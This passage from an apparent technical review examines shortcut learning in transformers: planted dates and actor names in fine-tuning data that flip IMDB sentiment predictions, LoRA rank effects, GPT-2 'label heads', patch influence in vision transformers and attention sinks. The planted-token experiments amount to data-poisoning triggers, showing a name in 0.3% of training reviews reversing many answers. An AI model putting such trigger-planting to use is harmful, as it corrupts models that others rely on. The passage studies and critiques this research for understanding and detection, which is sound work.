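The date decided almost every prediction. The paper does not name the model or dataset behind these counts, but their total matches the IMDB test set, which has 12,500 reviews per label. If the counts come from that set, the date for label 0 led to the wrong answer in at least 97% of reviews with label 1, and the date for label 1 did so in at least 95% of reviews with label 0.

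These rates are higher than the 76% calculated earlier for a classifier that always follows its top word. In that swap test, the foreign word appeared with nine words that each fully revealed another label, whereas here the date appeared only with ordinary words, most of which are weak evidence. The date's absence was also informative, because the date occurred in the training texts of only one label. In a single-token-sufficient task, the absence of one word is very weak evidence about the label.

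The position of the planted tokens made little difference, and country names and HTML tags had similar effects to dates. Rewriting texts with a language model reduced the success rate of such manipulation from 50.1% to 18.8% in one test.

### The effect of matrix rank

Raising the rank had opposite effects depending on how many tokens Mateos Salles and colleagues planted in each text. They planted tokens in half of the texts and measured reliance as the difference in accuracy between test texts with planted tokens and the same kind of texts without them. As the rank increased, this gap widened with one planted token per text but usually narrowed when planted tokens equaled 10% of a text's length. The table shows the gap in percentage points for the heavier planting.

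| Dataset and model | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, Arctic (22 million parameters) | 20.1 | 8.3 | 7.0 |
| IMDB, OpenELM (270 million) | 18.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| IMDB, Llama 3 (8 billion) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| CommonsenseQA, Arctic (22 million) | 9.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| CommonsenseQA, OpenELM (3 billion) | 4.6 | 10.0 | 8.8 |

Mateos Salles and colleagues conclude that a higher rank makes models more robust to heavy planting. The IMDB results fit this, but two of the CommonsenseQA results in the table do not. A small gap in accuracy between planted and ordinary texts is also weak evidence of robustness, because the planted tokens in these tests always agree with the correct label and can improve accuracy only by correcting errors. A model that correctly classifies about 97% of ordinary texts can gain at most about 3 points, even if it would follow the planted token every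 time the token and the text disagreed.

The same problem affects the comparisons of model size and training time. A Mistral model with 24 billion parameters had a gap of 12.3 points on IMDB, much larger than the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's gap. For the smallest Arctic model at rank 1, the gap fell from 20.1 points after 500 training steps to 5.3 after 30,000. The drop could mean that the model relied less on the planted tokens, or only that it made fewer errors without them.

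In *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, Mateos Salles (2026) proposes an explanation for the two effects of rank. A planted token shifts the representation of every text in much the same direction, so even a rank of 1 can capture the shift. A text's meaning involves many directions, so a higher rank helps more in learning from it. Mateos Salles argues that with light planting, the token alone is enough to minimise the training loss, and extra rank only makes the model rely on it more. With heavy planting, the token no longer explains all the training data, so extra rank helps the model learn from the meaning.

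Mateos Salles does not present this as a proof, and one step is doubtful. Half of the texts had no planted token under either condition, so the token left the same share of the data unexplained in both. A simpler possibility is that a low-rank adapter has trouble detecting one token among hundreds. Extra rank would then help it find a single planted token. With heavy planting, extra rank would mainly help the adapter with the rest of the text, leaving fewer errors for the planted tokens to correct.

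In one head of the smallest model, attention was more concentrated in a review with planted dates than in one without, with an entropy of about 6.9 compared with 7.6. If the unit is bits, these values are equivalent to even attention over about 119 and 193 tokens. An entropy of 6.9 is too high for any single token, including a planted date, to have received nearly all the attention.

The training objective may also matter. Mateos Salles fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on small pictures with planted visual marks and found it robust to them. The proposed reason is that the captions never mention the marks, so using a mark would pull an image away from its caption. But a mark that always accompanies one class could also help the model match images to that class's caption. CLIP recognises many everyday objects before fine-tuning, so a new cue may have had little error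 left to reduce.

### Actor names in film reviews

A cue can dominate even if very few training texts contain it. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on short extracts from IMDB reviews. They inserted one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones. Only about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews contained an inserted name. They tested the model on three versions of about 10,000 extracts that differed only in the actor's name.

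| Correct label | Accuracy with the "positive" name | Accuracy with the original name | Accuracy with the "negative" name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

A name associated with the opposite label reversed at least 35% of the correct answers on positive reviews and 52% on negative ones. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, such a name caused an error in every test review. A name that appeared in only 0.1% of the reviews and matched the label 80% of the time lowered accuracy by 4 points.

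This result is compatible with gradient starvation, in which common cues reduce the error before the model can learn rare ones from it. The model classified only 77% of the reviews correctly with their original names, so the common words left plenty of error for the planted names to reduce.

### Heads that settle on a label early

To trace how the name affected the prediction, Eshuijs and colleagues ran the model on a review with the planted name and on the same review with a neutral name, then copied the output of individual components from one run into the other. Three attention heads in the last two layers had the largest direct effect. The researchers call them label heads because they take information from the name and add evidence for one label at the final position, where the model makes its prediction. That information came mainly from the MLP layers, especially the first.

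In GPT-2, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so the vector at the name cannot reflect anything later in the review. Eshuijs and colleagues call this a premature decision because the label heads favour a label based on only part of the review. "Premature" refers to the position in the text, since the heads themselves are near the end of the network. Other heads still use the rest of the review, and the prediction combines the outputs of all the heads.

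The path from the first MLP layer through the label heads accounts for much, but not all, of the effect. When Eshuijs and colleagues copied only this path from a run with the "negative" name into a run with a neutral name, they reproduced 57% of the drop in accuracy on positive reviews and 69% of the rise on negative ones.

They turned this finding into an attribution method, head-based token attribution. It first selects the set H of heads whose outputs strongly favour one label. The score of token i is then

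$$\sum_{h \in H} A_{h,i}\, d_{h,i}$$

where $A_{h,i}$ is the attention weight that head h gives token i at the final position, and $d_{h,i}$ measures how strongly the information the head reads there favours one label over the other. In a one-layer, one-head classifier, this is the attention weight times the value projection, or the token's contribution to the margin. For the polarized classifier in the earlier comparison of attribution methods, the score would be 5.46 for "okkin" and 0.03 for each other word. In the averaging classifier it would be 0.57 for every word. The method would thus reveal the imbalance without deleting or replacing anything.

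In deeper models, the score belongs to a position, which may contain information from earlier tokens. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that a full stop's score could reflect the whole sentence. In the rating "4/10", their method gives "10" a higher score than "4", because the meaning is clear only once both numbers have appeared.

In a test of how well each method separated planted names from random ones, head-based attribution and LIME ranked the names about equally well, and both did better than integrated gradients. Head-based attribution left a wider gap between the two groups of scores, which makes it easier to choose a threshold. It also needs only one run of the model per text, whereas LIME used 3,000.

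Disabling the label heads removed most of the reliance on the names. The average accuracy loss from a name with the opposite association fell from 30 points to 6, while accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point. Nearly all the remaining loss came from the "positive" name in negative reviews, which still lowered accuracy by about 11 points, while the "negative" name in positive reviews lowered it by less than one point.

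GPT-2 had therefore learned to use the rest of the review, mostly through other heads. This resembles the small multi-head classifiers whose heads concentrate on different words. In such models, disabling the head that concentrates on a dominant token can restore the influence of the other tokens, which isn't possible in a classifier with only one head.

### Influential patches in images

Researchers can use images to study single-token influence without planting a cue. A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) split each image into 196 patches, removed one patch at a time, and measured how much the model's confidence in the correct class fell. Because a transformer accepts sequences of any length, they could leave a patch out instead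 of filling the gap with grey or blurred pixels.

They then compared patches inside and outside a box that human annotators had drawn around the object. One measure divides the influence of the most influential patch outside the box by that of the most influential patch inside, so a value above 1 means the most influential patch overall lies outside the box.

Kang and colleagues applied this to the ImageNet validation set, leaving out images in which the box covered almost the whole image. They tested three models with the same architecture but different training. One learned from labelled images, and the other two, DINO and MAE, first learned from unlabelled images.

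| Images | Trained with labels | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three models correct (26,317) | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| At least one model wrong (12,458) | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The average ratios are below 1, so the most influential patch usually lay on or near the object, but the ratio varies greatly between images. For the model trained with labels, the average ratio was 5.0 for space bars, 3.8 for hockey pucks and 3.4 for ping-pong balls, even on images that all three models classified correctly. These objects are often tiny, so their surroundings may be better evidence than the objects. In some other images, the most influential patches covered a watermark.

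Kang and colleagues also conclude that models rely more on irrelevant features when they misclassify an image. The higher ratios in the second row support this only indirectly, because they measure confidence in the correct class. A patch that caused a wrong answer by raising confidence in another class might not stand out.

The study shows that single patches outside the object can matter more than any patch on it, and that training affects how often this happens. It does not show how much of a prediction depends on one patch. A ratio of 5 could mean that one patch determines the prediction, or that removing it lowers confidence by 0.5 percentage points while removing any patch on the object lowers it by at most 0.1. Deletion can also fail to reveal a dominant patch if the remaining patches are enough to support the prediction, as with the dominant word in the polarized classifier.

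### Sparse attention in language models

The evidence from large language models without a classification task concerns attention, not influence. Varre and colleagues compared two 7-billion-parameter models released by Apple researchers on 1,000 samples from the Pile, a large text collection, using at most 256 tokens of each sample. The models have the same settings and training compute, but one uses softmax attention and the other uses sigmoid attention without normalisation.

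A head's sparsity score is its largest attention weight at each position divided by the sum of its weights there, averaged over positions and samples. Dividing by the sum makes the models comparable, since sigmoid weights don't have to add up to 1. On texts of 256 tokens, a head that spread its attention evenly over all available tokens would score about 0.02.

The softmax model's heads had clearly higher scores overall. Varre and colleagues plot the two distributions but don't give averages. They add that earlier work found a similar difference in models with 1 billion parameters. These results agree with the theory, in which tokens compete for a fixed total of attention and the weights become sparse as a result.

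The score does not show which token receives the attention. A head that always puts 90% of its weight on the first token scores 0.9, and so does a head that puts 90% on a different, relevant token at each position. The first pattern may be a useless effect of training, but the second could be what the task requires.

### Why attention sinks form

An attention sink is a token that receives most of a head's attention from many positions, although it often carries little information. It is usually the first token of the text, such as a special marker that opens every input, but it can also be a punctuation mark.

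Researchers have proposed several functions for sinks. Softmax weights always add to 1, so a head cannot attend to nothing. If it has nothing useful to contribute, it can give most of its weight to a token with a very small value vector, which almost switches the head off. A sink can also supply a constant vector that acts as a fixed bias. Varre and colleagues mention two further proposals, that sinks keep the representations of different tokens from becoming too similar and that they help group tokens into clusters.

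Varre and colleagues argue that these functions do not explain why the weight goes to a single token, since a head could produce the same bias by attending to several. They extend the value-softmax model to a sequence in which every position must produce the same output. All positions then shift their attention to the same token, the one that starts with the largest value projection. On this account, a sink can form because of how softmax attention learns, even if the task allows the weight to stay spread out.

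The extended model does not explain why the sink is so often the first token of a text. The winner is called token 0 because the model numbers tokens by their initial value projections, not by their position in the text. In a language model, the first token likely has a further advantage because it is the only one that every position can attend to.

The explanations also differ on what a sink contributes. In the value-softmax model, the winning token has the largest value projection and supplies nearly all the output. If a sink switches a head off, its value vector must be small. Measuring the value vectors of sinks would therefore help distinguish the two, though different heads may fit different explanations. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that raw attention weight predicted the effects of deletions poorly, which suggests that many highly attended tokens contribute little.

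The word-pair experiment by Varre and colleagues suggests that sinks can result from their usefulness to the model combined with a bias in training. When the training loss counted only the final prediction, almost no sinks formed with any attention function. More formed when the loss also covered the earlier random tokens, where the best prediction is the same at every position. The need for a constant output seems to have made sinks useful in this task, and softmax then made a single token more likely to supply that output.

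### From sparse attention to influence

Even if each head in a language model concentrated on a single token, one token would not necessarily decide the output. A typical model with 7 billion parameters has around a thousand heads, which may attend to different tokens. Each layer also adds its result to the vector already at a position, so information can bypass attention. A position that receives much of the attention in a later layer may also contain information from several tokens, as in the small two-layer classifiers.

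Like the CLS token in the small classifiers, a sink that is the same in every input cannot indicate the label by itself, but the weight it takes affects how much the informative tokens contribute.

One token can also determine a large model's output when attention is not sparse. The planted dates determined nearly every prediction in one experiment, although attention in the head measured in a related experiment was spread over many tokens. Sparse attention is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for one token to have this effect.

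### What these studies leave untested

None of these studies ran a swap test on a large language model with text in which many tokens each reveal the label. A language identification task would come close to meeting that condition. The LoRA experiments used one planted token among words that only weakly indicated the label, and the comparison of softmax and sigmoid models had no label to flip.

The models are also much weaker than the strongest of 2026. The largest in the LoRA experiments had 24 billion parameters, and the detailed account of label heads comes from GPT-2. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task may make it rely more on single tokens than giving it instructions or examples in its prompt. Mateos Salles found that vision-language models did not adopt a planted visual cue from examples in the prompt.

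In the three-password test described earlier, Zhang and colleagues gave competing cues to a language model that had no special training on them. But the passwords differed from one another, so the result doesn't show whether the model would rely on a single cue when all of them agreed.
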